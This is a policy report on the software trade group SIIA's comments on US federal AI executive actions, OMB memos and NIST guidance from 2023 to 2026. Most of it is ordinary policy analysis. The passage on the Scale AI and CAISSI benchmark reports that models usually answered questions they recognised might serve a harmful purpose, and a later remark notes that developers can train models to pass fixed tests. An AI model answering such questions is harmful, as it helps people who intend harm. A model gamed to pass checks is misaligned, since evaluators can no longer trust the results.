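# The Software &amp; Information Industry Association's comments on federal AI executive actions and NIST, 2023 to 2026

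## SIIA and the federal AI policies it commented on

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a US trade association for companies that make software, sell data and analytics, publish information or supply technology to schools. From 2023 to 2026 it sent the federal government comments on artificial intelligence (AI). Many concerned Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and SIIA went on to advise his administration.

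### Members and their interests

SIIA (2019) claimed more than 800 members. The figure was over 450 in July 2023 and nearly 400 in SIIA's *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025), so the association has either shrunk or changed how it counts members. It describes itself as the only association that speaks for both the companies that develop and deploy AI and those that create the information AI systems use.

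In an annex to its July 2023 filing on national AI strategy, SIIA (2023) gave examples of members' AI tools. The annex includes Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, education companies such as Pearson and Turnitin, and sellers of legal, scientific and financial information such as RELX and Thomson Reuters. SIIA's *Media, Content & Publishing* also mentions small specialist publishers, non-profit associations that publish, and large business-to-business publishers.

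SIIA's members do not all want the same rules. If a hiring tool turns out to discriminate, its developer would prefer the law to focus on how the employer used it. The employer, known as the deployer because it put the tool to use, would prefer the law to make the developer disclose how it tested the tool. Publishers and developers also disagree over training data, since a publisher can sell licences for its archive only if developers need them. Some members, including RELX and Thomson Reuters, have both interests because they own large bodies of content and also build AI tools. SIIA has maintained that existing copyright law is adequate. Publishers and developers can both accept that position, probably because it leaves the courts to decide when training requires a licence.

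### What EO 14110 ordered

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. EO 14110 consisted largely of tasks for federal agencies. They had to write guidelines and policies, appoint AI officers and, in some cases, propose regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). By the end of 2024, the Biden administration reported that agencies had met their goals, except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025.

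The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, had to set rules for the government's own use of AI. It issued one memo in March 2024 on how agencies use AI and another in October 2024 on how they buy it. The March memo required safeguards for two classes of federal AI use, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting." SIIA had commented on a draft of that memo in December 2023.

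The technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department. NIST listed its tasks in December 2023: guidelines for evaluating AI and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), help with consensus standards, and testing environments.

Other parts of the Commerce Department had duties that affected companies more directly. The department was to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. It was also to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models on the providers' machines.

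These measures differ in legal force. An OMB memo binds federal agencies, but it also affects the software companies that sell to them, because an agency that must test a system before using it will write the test into the contract. NIST guidance is not binding, although it can become so when a statute or contract refers to it. A regulation binds private parties and carries penalties, but the agency needs authority from Congress and must normally publish a draft, take comments and answer the significant ones. SIIA's comments to OMB were therefore trying to influence the terms on which its members sell to the government, while its comments to NIST concerned what the industry would come to regard as good practice.

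### How a comment works

Before acting, agencies often seek public views through a request for information (RFI). On 19 December 2023, NIST published an RFI about its tasks under EO 14110, covering red-teaming, the risks of generative AI, synthetic content and global technical standards. Responses were due by 2 February 2024. NIST promised to post them online and use them to draft guidance, which it would then release for another round of comment.

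SIIA and other industry associations thought 45 days over the winter holidays was too little time to comment. In a joint letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, they asked NIST for 60 more days. NIST's notice still gives 2 February as the closing date.

A comment can supply facts the agency lacks, offer wording, warn of side effects and put an objection on the public record, but it cannot compel the agency to do anything. An agency doesn't have to reply to a response to a request for information, and NIST may drop a suggestion without explanation. Each comment also competes with others. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted over 80 substantive comments on a single NIST request about the security of AI agents. Other commenters may well have asked for the same things as SIIA, so a match between SIIA's request and the final document is weak evidence of its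 influence.

### The framework, the institute and the change of president

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023 is a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST is now revising the framework, which SIIA has treated as the foundation of federal AI policy since before EO 14110.

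The AI Safety Institute was the part of NIST that tested new models with the companies that made them. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that both Republicans and Democrats saw it as important. The Commerce Department used a different name when it announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

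A second renaming followed in autumn 2026. On 29 September Trump ordered a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains at NIST, and its task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* is almost word for word the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still consults the public, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI increases what a user can do.

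Trump revoked EO 14110 in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other actions. The revocation did not by itself withdraw the two OMB memos, and Wiley advised clients to watch for their replacement or revision. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (EO 14179) on removing barriers to American AI leadership. He told agencies to review their actions under EO 14110, to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, and to prepare an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then issued an RFI on the plan with a deadline of 15 March. Just Security lists OpenAI, the News/Media Alliance and the Center for Democracy & Technology among the respondents.

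### SIIA's position before EO 14110

SIIA had settled its main views before Biden signed any executive action on AI. In July 2019 it commented on NIST's draft plan for federal work on AI standards. SIIA wanted tools for auditing AI systems to be developed early, especially for systems used in decisions that seriously affect people, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Once a few tools existed, it wanted NIST to bring together regulators, industry and civil society to discuss whether the tools were useful and could be applied elsewhere. SIIA agreed with NIST that the place of ethics in a standard should depend on the degree of risk to humans. It also asked for respect for companies' proprietary data and models, but did not explain how much of a model an auditor should see.

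Four years later OSTP asked for views on a national AI strategy, and SIIA welcomed the request in a press statement. SIIA's filing of 7 July 2023 is the fullest account of its position. SIIA thought every AI system, even a low-risk one, should follow good practice in testing and evaluation. It thought self-assessment and more transparency would be enough for most systems, perhaps with a voluntary code of conduct. It said high-risk systems and uses needed further guardrails, and that the government should adopt one definition of "high risk". As a starting point, it offered a definition from Google, an SIIA member, that covers applications posing "a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or threatening access to essential services.

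Agencies already familiar with a sector would apply the definition there and choose the accountability measures. SIIA, which has members in the education sector, added that not every use of AI in education would count as high-risk.

For discrimination and similar harms, SIIA looked first to existing law. Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, applies whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. SIIA said new regulation might be appropriate where AI "clearly presents a unique and unmistakable obstacle" to longstanding policy goals. Privacy was the major exception. SIIA urged Congress to pass a comprehensive federal privacy law, citing an estimate that a patchwork of state laws would cost businesses $1 trillion over ten years.

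Foundation models are general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. SIIA wanted any formal restrictions on them to target worrying uses, not development. It credited the idea to IBM, which is not an SIIA member. The approach suits developers best, because a law that mainly regulates use puts more of the legal risk on the banks, schools and employers that deploy a model, and on SIIA members that build a developer's model into their own products.

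SIIA's blueprint for AI oversight, also from July 2023, made six requests based on these views. SIIA called for a federal law on high-risk systems that would draw on NIST's expertise and the AI RMF. It wanted Congress to give existing agencies formal responsibility and funding, and not to create a new digital regulator. Federal law would override state law (preemption), and copyright and patent law would stay neutral between technologies.

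The blueprint also favoured "effective oversight rather than strict enforcement", which is the least developed part of SIIA's position. SIIA's OSTP filing had praised the Food and Drug Administration's review of AI medical devices as perhaps the most robust federal process for high-risk AI. That review works because the agency can keep a device off the market, but SIIA did not say which other agencies, if any, should have a similar power.

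### The main filings

SIIA wrote some of these documents alone and signed others with allied groups. A joint letter is weaker evidence of what SIIA itself wanted, since every signatory had to accept the text. SIIA led one letter about NIST to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) also signed it. The software association BSA announced another letter to Lutnick, dated 12 February, from ten groups. It must be from 2026, because Lutnick took office later in February 2025.

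| Date | Addressee | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (Commerce) | AI accountability | SIIA comment |
| 7 July 2023 | OSTP | National AI strategy | SIIA comment |
| December 2023 | OMB | Draft memo on agencies' use of AI | SIIA comment |
| Winter 2023–24 | NIST | More time to answer the RFI on EO 14110 | Joint letter |
| 2024 | NIST | AI guidance under EO 14110 | SIIA comments |
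| April 2024 | Commerce Department | Proposed rule on cloud services | SIIA comment |
| 2025 or 2026 | Commerce Secretary | NIST's role in AI policy | Letter led by SIIA |
| 12 February 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Future of the AI RMF | Joint letter |
| 26 February 2026 | US Senate | Future of AI Innovation Act | SIIA statement |

### The two views SIIA argued against

Some critics of the industry want binding safeguards that cover AI broadly. They see a weakness in SIIA's scheme, because high-risk systems must be identified before they do harm, and under self-assessment the company selling the product usually makes that decision. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI with cars. Government engineers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and set national standards, while AI companies largely police themselves. SIIA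 had argued in 2023 that "vague, overbroad, or unnecessarily burdensome regulations" would hold American firms back against foreign rivals and keep small firms from competing with large ones.

SIIA's approach of regulating uses of AI fits credit scoring well, because the danger there plainly depends on the use. With chemistry, it is harder to say whether the danger lies in the use or in the model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a 600-question test that Scale AI built with CAISSI and ran on about 30 leading models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. A rule about uses would apply to the person who misused such an answer, probably too late to prevent harm, and would leave the model unchanged.

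The Trump administration, by contrast, came to treat Biden-era safety work as an obstacle. When Lutnick announced CAISI, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited growth in AI to the removal of constraints that the previous administration had placed on developers. The concern is a serious one, because voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice once customers and courts expect it, and a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse a test.

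SIIA also disliked prescriptive rules, but it did not consider NIST's work prescriptive. It had applauded the AI Safety Institute's strategy under Biden, and in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) it asked Congress to empower NIST and CAISI. SIIA reasoned that companies need benchmarks from somewhere, and in its 2025 priorities it warned that without enough resources the United States would end up outsourcing testing and oversight to foreign governments.

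In practice, the administration has moved some way towards that position. CAISI remained responsible for voluntary testing agreements, and by May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its funding has not kept pace. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

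## What SIIA asked of the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

OMB published its draft memo on agencies' use of AI on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed EO 14110. SIIA filed its comments on 5 December, the last day of the comment period. OMB issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. Under Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. SIIA's requests can therefore be compared with final memos from two administrations.

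### How the draft memo worked

Under the draft by OMB (2023), an agency first had to classify each of its AI uses. A use was rights-impacting if the output served as "a basis for decision or action" with a significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical resources. It was safety-impacting if it could "meaningfully impact" the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed purposes it presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting, such as running dams, scoring credit and deciding asylum claims. An agency's Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption for a particular system after a documented risk assessment.

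For AI in either class, the minimum practices required the agency to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, evaluate it independently and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for disparities between demographic groups and consult the people affected. Where practicable, it had to notify people when AI meaningfully influenced a decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and let them opt out. They could also appeal to a human. An agency that had not adopted these practices by 1 August 2024 had to stop using the system.

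The Chief AI Officer could waive any of the practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency then had 30 days to report the waiver to OMB but did not have to tell the public.

### What SIIA wanted to change

In its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023), SIIA strongly agreed with OMB's risk-based approach but objected that OMB had applied it by "defining virtually all applications as high-risk", which would make it difficult or impossible for agencies to adopt AI.

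SIIA wanted to limit the definition of safety-impacting AI to systems that pose a risk of "loss of human life or serious physical injury". This would have excluded systems whose only risks were harassment, damage to mental health, environmental damage or threats to elections. SIIA said it wanted to avoid covering low-risk activities, but a fault in voting infrastructure can do grave damage without injuring anyone.

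SIIA's proposal on rights was stronger. It wanted to exclude AI that is only "incidental or accessory" to a decision, such as a tool that schedules interviews for a benefits office but has no influence on who receives money. It also wanted to cover only decisions that existing law already regulates, such as discrimination and consumer protection law. SIIA had also found an inconsistency in OMB's drafting. The definition covered AI whose output was "a basis" for a decision, while the list of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome, so an agency could not tell which test to apply.

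SIIA also proposed "flipping the presumption" for some of the minimum practices, so that OMB would recommend rather than require them, depending on the level of risk. Agencies would determine that level under the AI RMF. The further practices for rights-impacting AI would apply only to high-risk systems for which an impact assessment had already pointed to negative effects.

The AI RMF is poorly suited to this job. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, quote NIST's statement that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation that tolerates a lot of risk can follow the framework and take few or no precautions. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo while working at the White House, so she has an interest in defending it, but the point holds. SIIA also wanted more consistency across agencies, yet two agencies could apply the AI RMF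 correctly to the same product and end up with different safeguards.

SIIA thought the agency, as the deployer, should carry out impact assessments and monitoring because it is closer to the intended use. The draft already gave agencies these duties. In its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB used similar reasoning when it declined to check compliance through FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services. A tool that summarises text needs different tests depending on whether it summarises news articles or veterans' applications for benefits.

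SIIA wanted to limit what developers had to disclose, although an agency can assess a product properly only if the developer tells it enough. The draft required agencies to document the origin, quality and breadth of the data behind a system, or to get "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor. SIIA called a compilation of training data "a confidential commercial secret with significant competitive value". It suggested summaries, in which a vendor might state, for instance, that it had trained a model on medical literature without identifying the articles.

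SIIA added that an agency would learn more from testing a system than from studying its training data. That is often true, but testers find faults only in the cases they think to try, and knowing what the data lacks helps them choose those cases. OMB kept the duties on vendor data, citing research that flawed training data affects later performance. It also said that "sufficient descriptive information" already allowed for detailed summaries.

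SIIA asked OMB to replace the word "copyright" in the procurement section with "intellectual property", partly because all three branches of government were still considering how copyright applies to AI. Other commenters wanted agencies to record any licences that developers had obtained for training material. SIIA did not ask for this, though its publishing members might have welcomed it.

### The dispute over independent evaluation

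SIIA called independent evaluation "extremely burdensome" for agencies and thought self-assessment and more transparency would be enough for most systems. The evaluation it asked OMB to drop was an internal review of the impact assessment and test results. OMB had not asked for outside auditors. The Chief AI Officer, an agency oversight board or an existing testing office could do the review, provided they had not been directly involved in developing the system.

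The burden could still be real for a small agency with few AI specialists. SIIA proposed a better remedy elsewhere in the same filing. It asked OMB to build a central technical team that would help several agencies with testing and monitoring, modeled on 18F and the United States Digital Service, two of the federal government's in-house technology units. A shared team would save money, and the office that wants a product would not be the only one judging it.

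OMB received 208 comments and summarised them without naming the commenters. Many of the critics wanted stricter rules. Some asked OMB to ban predictive policing and emotion recognition, to make agencies publish source code and training data, or to tie agency budgets to compliance. They proposed publishing waivers, limiting their duration, reviewing them periodically or abolishing them. They also wanted agencies to notify people before using rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI.

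These demands matter because someone who loses a federal benefit cannot get it from another provider. If the office that chose the software also certifies it, and the claimant never learns that software played a part, nobody with a reason to look for an error can find it. The problem is worse when the agency privately grants itself a waiver.

Critics worried that the draft's waivers made it too flexible, but SIIA thought the waivers gave too little relief because every system started with the full set of practices. SIIA also wrote that Chief AI Officers could "seek" waivers, when they could actually grant them, so the draft was more flexible than SIIA suggested.

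SIIA made a narrower request about notice and opt-outs, asking for exceptions where either would undermine fraud detection or an open investigation. There is a strong case for an exception to the opt-out, since fraudsters would use it to avoid detection. Withholding notice is harder to justify once the agency has acted, because people who were wrongly flagged need to know.

OMB drew roughly this distinction in M-24-10. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to address fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct criminal investigations, but they had to notify people of adverse decisions, including "deeming a transaction fraudulent". They could delay the notice during an active investigation. OMB also kept the independent evaluation requirement and tightened the waiver rules by requiring Chief AI Officers to certify each waiver every year and publish a summary of the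 reasons. It rejected a stronger general rule on advance notice as impractical, but told agencies to give notice before a significant action wherever feasible.

The Trump administration did not adopt self-assessment either. In M-25-21, OMB required a review by someone inside the agency who had not helped develop the system, with the reviewer's comments going to the official who signs off on the risk. OMB also kept the annual certification and public summaries of waivers. It removed the duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to offer an opt-out, which Friedler and Selbst interpret as a shift away from individual rights. SIIA had asked only for exceptions to those duties. Affected people can still appeal "when appropriate", but someone who doesn't know that AI was involved may not know what to challenge.

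### The comparison with the EU AI Act

To support its complaint about breadth, SIIA claimed that the EU AI Act defined high-risk applications more narrowly than OMB's draft did. It cited no article of the Act, which was not yet final. EU negotiators reached a political agreement later that week.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, supports SIIA's claim. Apart from AI in products already covered by safety law, the Act limits high-risk uses to a fixed list, and a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. OMB's draft used open-ended definitions and gave lists only as examples. Those lists included the control of industrial emissions, which the EU list does not mention.

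Although an AI system was more likely to count as high-risk under OMB's draft, an SIIA member that developed such a system would face heavier legal duties under the EU Act. That Act places duties directly on private developers and deployers and bans some practices, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. OMB's draft bound only federal agencies, banned no use of AI and allowed waivers.

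### An example: software that detects plagiarism

Suppose that a federal military academy uses software to score students' essays for signs of copying or AI-written text. An instructor looks at the score and decides whether to begin disciplinary proceedings. (Most schools and universities are outside OMB's rules, which cover agencies' own use of AI and do not set conditions for federal grants.)

Errors in such software can affect some groups more than others. The Center for American Progress, in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024), warned that AI detectors had led to false accusations against students. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* cites a 2023 study in which detectors consistently misclassified non-native English speakers' writing as AI-generated but classified native speakers' writing accurately. Comparing accuracy between groups would reveal a disparity that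 an overall score could hide.

The draft would probably have required the academy to make that comparison. OMB presumed that "detecting student cheating or plagiarism" was a rights-impacting use, so the full set of practices applied if the score meaningfully influenced the outcome. An accused student would have been notified and able to appeal to a person, unless the Chief AI Officer had waived those practices or decided that the system was not rights-impacting.

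SIIA, whose members include the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin, questioned this entry but did not ask OMB to delete it. It wrote that plagiarism might affect a "right to intellectual property" while surveillance might affect privacy, and asked whether OMB could treat those rights the same way. The intellectual property right here is that of the author whose work a student copied, and SIIA did not discuss the interest of a student whom the software wrongly accuses.

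Under SIIA's wording, the academy could call the software "accessory" and skip the safeguards if the instructor compared the passages and reached an independent view. If a high score led automatically to proceedings, the software would be more than accessory, and the academy would then ask whether existing law regulates the decision and how risky the system is under the AI RMF. Even if it found a high risk, it might not need an independent evaluation.

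In M-24-10, OMB kept plagiarism on the list but changed the definition of rights-impacting AI, which now had to serve as "a principal basis for a decision or action". The academy would start by presuming that its software qualified. If the instructor really made an independent judgement, the Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption, but would have to publish a summary of the reasons.

M-25-21 lists no education uses among those presumed to be high-impact, but its definition of "high-impact AI" still includes effects on a person's "access to education". Software that served as the principal basis for an expulsion would therefore probably qualify, though software that led only to a lower mark probably would not. Even for high-impact AI, OMB no longer explicitly requires agencies to compare performance across demographic groups, although they must look for adverse impacts, including possible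 violations of civil rights law. The academy might therefore test its software properly and still miss the problem with non-native speakers.

### How the final memos compare with SIIA's requests

OMB said it had adjusted its definitions after some commenters called them too broad, but it did not say which commenters had persuaded it.

| SIIA's request | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
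| Limit safety-impacting AI to death or serious physical injury | Rejected. Covers "human life or well-being", the environment and infrastructure | Mostly rejected. Environment gone, but covers "human health and safety" and infrastructure |
| Exclude AI that is incidental to a decision | Partly matched. Output must be "a principal basis for a decision or action" | Matched. Same test, with a note that AI can form part of a high-impact process without qualifying |
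| Cover only decisions that existing law regulates | Rejected. Covers any "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on listed rights | Rejected. Covers any "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on listed interests |
| Make some practices optional, according to risk under the AI RMF | Rejected. AI RMF is a source of additional good practice | Rejected, though small, short pilots are exempt |
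| Use self-assessment for most systems | Rejected | Rejected |
| Accept summaries of training data | Partly matched. Vendor may give "sufficient descriptive information" if the agency cannot get the data | Matched. Requires "a summary of the data used" |
| Make the deployer responsible for assessment | Matched, as in the draft | Matched |
| Limit notice and opt-outs in fraud cases and investigations | Partly matched. Opt-out exception, but notice remains | Went further. Both duties gone for all uses |
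| Replace "copyright" with "intellectual property" | Matched | Clause gone |

### Buying AI

M-24-10's provisions on procurement were only recommendations, and OMB asked for separate comments before writing binding rules. In a summary of its 2024 response, SIIA proposed that vendors supply information about their products, such as in short documents called AI service cards, while agencies take responsibility for deployment and risk assessment. It also asked for standard contract terms, protection for intellectual property, and use of the AI RMF and international standards. SIIA wanted agencies to give priority to products that follow guidelines for responsible AI, and to consider principles written by the companies themselves.

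The procurement memo, M-24-18, dated 24 September 2024, left agencies responsible for managing risk, as SIIA wanted. But it also required them, in a passage that Friedler and Selbst quote, to make sure that purchases of AI affecting rights or safety complied with M-24-10. Its replacement, M-25-22, is more direct about high-impact uses: "Contracts must ensure compliance with minimum risk management practices." Under both memos, a vendor may still have to provide the evidence for an assessment that it leaves to the agency.

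In M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost. According to Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance*, the memo includes intellectual property provisions and protections against dependence on a single vendor. SIIA had raised the subject of intellectual property. The protections against dependence mainly help the government as a customer and could take business from an established supplier.

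SIIA had also urged agencies to consider equity when choosing AI products. The Trump administration moved away from that request, and Friedler and Selbst found that M-25-21 no longer used the words "equity" and "bias". M-25-22 applies the minimum practices in M-25-21 to contracts, and agencies had until April 2026 to document those practices for their high-impact systems. A separate July 2025 order on "ideologically neutral" models called for further terms in federal contracts for language models.

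## What SIIA asked of NIST's guidance and the AI Safety Institute

SIIA made the AI RMF the basis of its federal AI policy, but it seems to have had little part in writing it. SIIA does not appear among the 106 responses from 2021 in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, or in NIST's lists for the two 2022 drafts, *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. Google, an SIIA member, commented all three times, as did BSA. When the framework came out, SIIA congratulated NIST on a "collaborative, transparent, and expert-driven process".

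### Standards, red-teaming and watermarks

SIIA was one of twelve groups that signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), a letter of 9 January asking NIST to extend its 2 February deadline. SIIA still met the original deadline.

In its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024), SIIA advised NIST to build its generative AI guide on existing standards and to write new material only where there were gaps. It recommended ISO/IEC 42001, a recent international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. Companies that already follow the standard would avoid duplicate paperwork. However, the standard covers an organisation's procedures, so a company can comply without knowing how a particular model will behave. Learning that requires testing, and SIIA acknowledged that methods for testing generative AI "remain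 in their infancy".

SIIA also wanted NIST to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers, and to distinguish public chatbots from custom tools that only a company's staff can use. It called pre-deployment impact assessments a best practice and said that tools affecting people's legal rights or access to essential services would need a more demanding assessment.

SIIA supported red-teaming but opposed a "checklist" approach, which it thought would constrain testers and draw their attention to isolated inputs and outputs rather than systemic risks. A developer can also train a model to pass a fixed list of tests. But without common tests, one developer can spend an afternoon on red-teaming and another three months, and a customer cannot compare their results. SIIA proposed best practices and case studies, which would help developers who want to test well but would not make their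 results comparable.

SIIA warned NIST not to rely on watermarks alone to identify synthetic content. A watermark is a signal embedded in AI-generated material so that software can recognise the material later. Skilled users can remove or copy a watermark, and it has little value unless most developers use it. It also cannot separate harmless synthetic content from misleading content, since a film studio's special effects and a forged video of a politician could carry the same mark. SIIA wanted NIST to combine watermarks with other ways of tracing the origin of content, and it urged the government to teach the public about generative AI.

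### Sorting the risks of generative AI

NIST published a draft of the Generative AI Profile in April 2024, with comments due by 2 June. The draft covered 12 risks, according to Hunton's *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, and contained more than 400 actions, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*.

SIIA (2024) called the draft a strong foundation but objected to the separate list of risks. The AI RMF is organised around seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. In a table, SIIA mapped 11 of the 12 risks to one or more of these characteristics. It wanted NIST to address the remaining risk, environmental impact, separately.

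SIIA gave three reasons for the change. Companies could use the same vocabulary for all their AI systems. NIST would not have to revise its list whenever research advanced or the law changed, as copyright law was doing at the time. Foreign governments, some of which had already compared their guidelines with the AI RMF, would find it easier to align with NIST.

NIST kept the list of 12 risks when it published the final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in July. It also matched each risk to the characteristics. The table shortens each characteristic to one word.

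| Risk | SIIA's table | NIST's final profile |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Safe | Safe, explainable |
| Confabulation (confident but false output) | Valid, explainable | Valid, explainable, safe, fair |
| Dangerous or violent content | Safe, accountable | Safe, secure |
| Data privacy | Private | Private, accountable, safe, secure |
| Environmental impact | None | Accountable, safe |
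| Bias and homogenization | Fair, accountable | Fair, valid |
| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance) | Explainable, fair | Explainable, fair, accountable, private, safe, valid |
| Information integrity (such as disinformation) | Valid, explainable | Valid, explainable, accountable, safe |
| Information security | Safe, secure | Safe, secure, private, valid |
| Intellectual property | Secure, accountable | Accountable, fair, private |
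| Obscene or abusive content | Safe, accountable, fair | Safe, fair, private |
| Value chain (third-party components) | Secure, accountable | All seven |

SIIA and NIST disagreed at least in part about every risk, which suggests that the characteristics are too broad to determine how a company should manage a particular risk. NIST put ten of the 12 risks under "safe", including weapons information and over-reliance on a chatbot, so a company learns little about either risk from that label.

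The specific risk names are more useful. In the final profile, NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, not with the characteristics. For weapons information, NIST suggests preparing a test plan before developing a highly capable model and involving national security professionals where a system may raise such risks. SIIA did not ask NIST to drop the names, so its scheme would not necessarily have removed these actions, but it would not have improved them. The scheme's main benefit would have been easier comparison with other frameworks.

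### The "foundational" actions

SIIA's objection to the word "foundational" mattered more in practice. NIST had told organisations to choose actions that suited their circumstances, but it had also marked some parts of the draft as foundational, meaning that organisations should treat the actions in them as "the minimum set of actions to be taken". SIIA counted over 315 such actions, most of the total, so an organisation that had to take them all would have few choices left.

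SIIA's main example was action MP-4.1-012, on making results reproducible. Among other things, it called on organisations to "share data publicly or privately using license and citation", track their experiments and record model versions. SIIA replied that sharing the data would create a security risk and could expose valuable intellectual property.

The action allowed private sharing under a licence, so a developer could have limited both dangers by choosing who received the data and on what terms. SIIA did not address that option. Its objection that NIST had made the action a minimum for many kinds of organisation was stronger, because a school that buys an AI tutor, for example, has no training data to share.

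SIIA wanted NIST to say which actions were for developers and which for deployers, to adjust them to the risk of each system, and to consider the burden on small companies. An appendix to its filing listed 52 actions and two groups of actions that it considered troublesome to varying degrees. SIIA gave five general grounds for revising them, including technical feasibility and unsettled law, but did not say which ground applied to which action, so NIST would have had to guess what was wrong with most of them.

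The final profile has no minimum set, and NIST describes all the actions as "suggested". LexBlog put their number at more than 200, about half as many as in the draft. The section that had contained MP-4.1-012 now has ten actions, and sharing data is not among them. The closest is for organisations to document how they select training data, "to the extent possible and according to applicable laws and policies".

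NIST did less to address the different roles of developers and deployers. It repeated the draft's warning that actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers, and left each organisation to work out which actions applied to it. A small deployer therefore has fewer actions to consider than before, but still gets little help deciding which ones apply.

NIST also made two changes close to those SIIA had requested. SIIA had complained that the draft used "generative AI" as a general term for dual-use foundation models. The final profile uses the term for generative foundation models and treats dual-use models as a subcategory. SIIA had also asked NIST to consider a system's architecture, training and openness. The final profile lists all three among the characteristics that affect risk and says organisations may tailor their measurements accordingly.

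### The dispute over outside audits

SIIA asked NIST to list third-party audits as a suggested action rather than a "must have." It argued that auditors had no standard tools or methods and that an audit could expose intellectual property or sensitive training data. SIIA had taken a stronger position on OMB's draft memo, objecting to mandatory independent evaluation even by an agency's own staff.

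The lack of standards is a good reason for caution about AI audits. In 2024, AI auditors had no rules comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors use, so a favourable report might have reassured customers without giving them much information.

A counterargument is that standards often develop from practice, so if companies wait for standards before hiring auditors, both will come later. In early 2019, SIIA asked for auditing tools to be developed; five years later, it cited their absence as a reason not to expect audits. Outside testing was already possible. METR, one of about 80 commenters on NIST's list for the draft profile, grew out of a team that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in 2023. Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets during such work.

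Outsiders may also find problems that a developer has missed or does not want to publicise. NIST's final profile cites a report that several widely used training datasets contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. People outside a company can make such discoveries only if they can inspect the data. NIST also says that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources, so people cannot tell whether a model was trained on their personal information.

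Some commenters on a later NIST draft, about the misuse of powerful models, wanted firmer checks on whether developers manage risks as they promise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) proposed a new practice of evaluating whether efforts to identify and reduce misuse work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, responding to the draft's first version, wanted guidance for a model's whole life, from an assessment before training to an analysis after an incident. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a system for reporting misuse after release.

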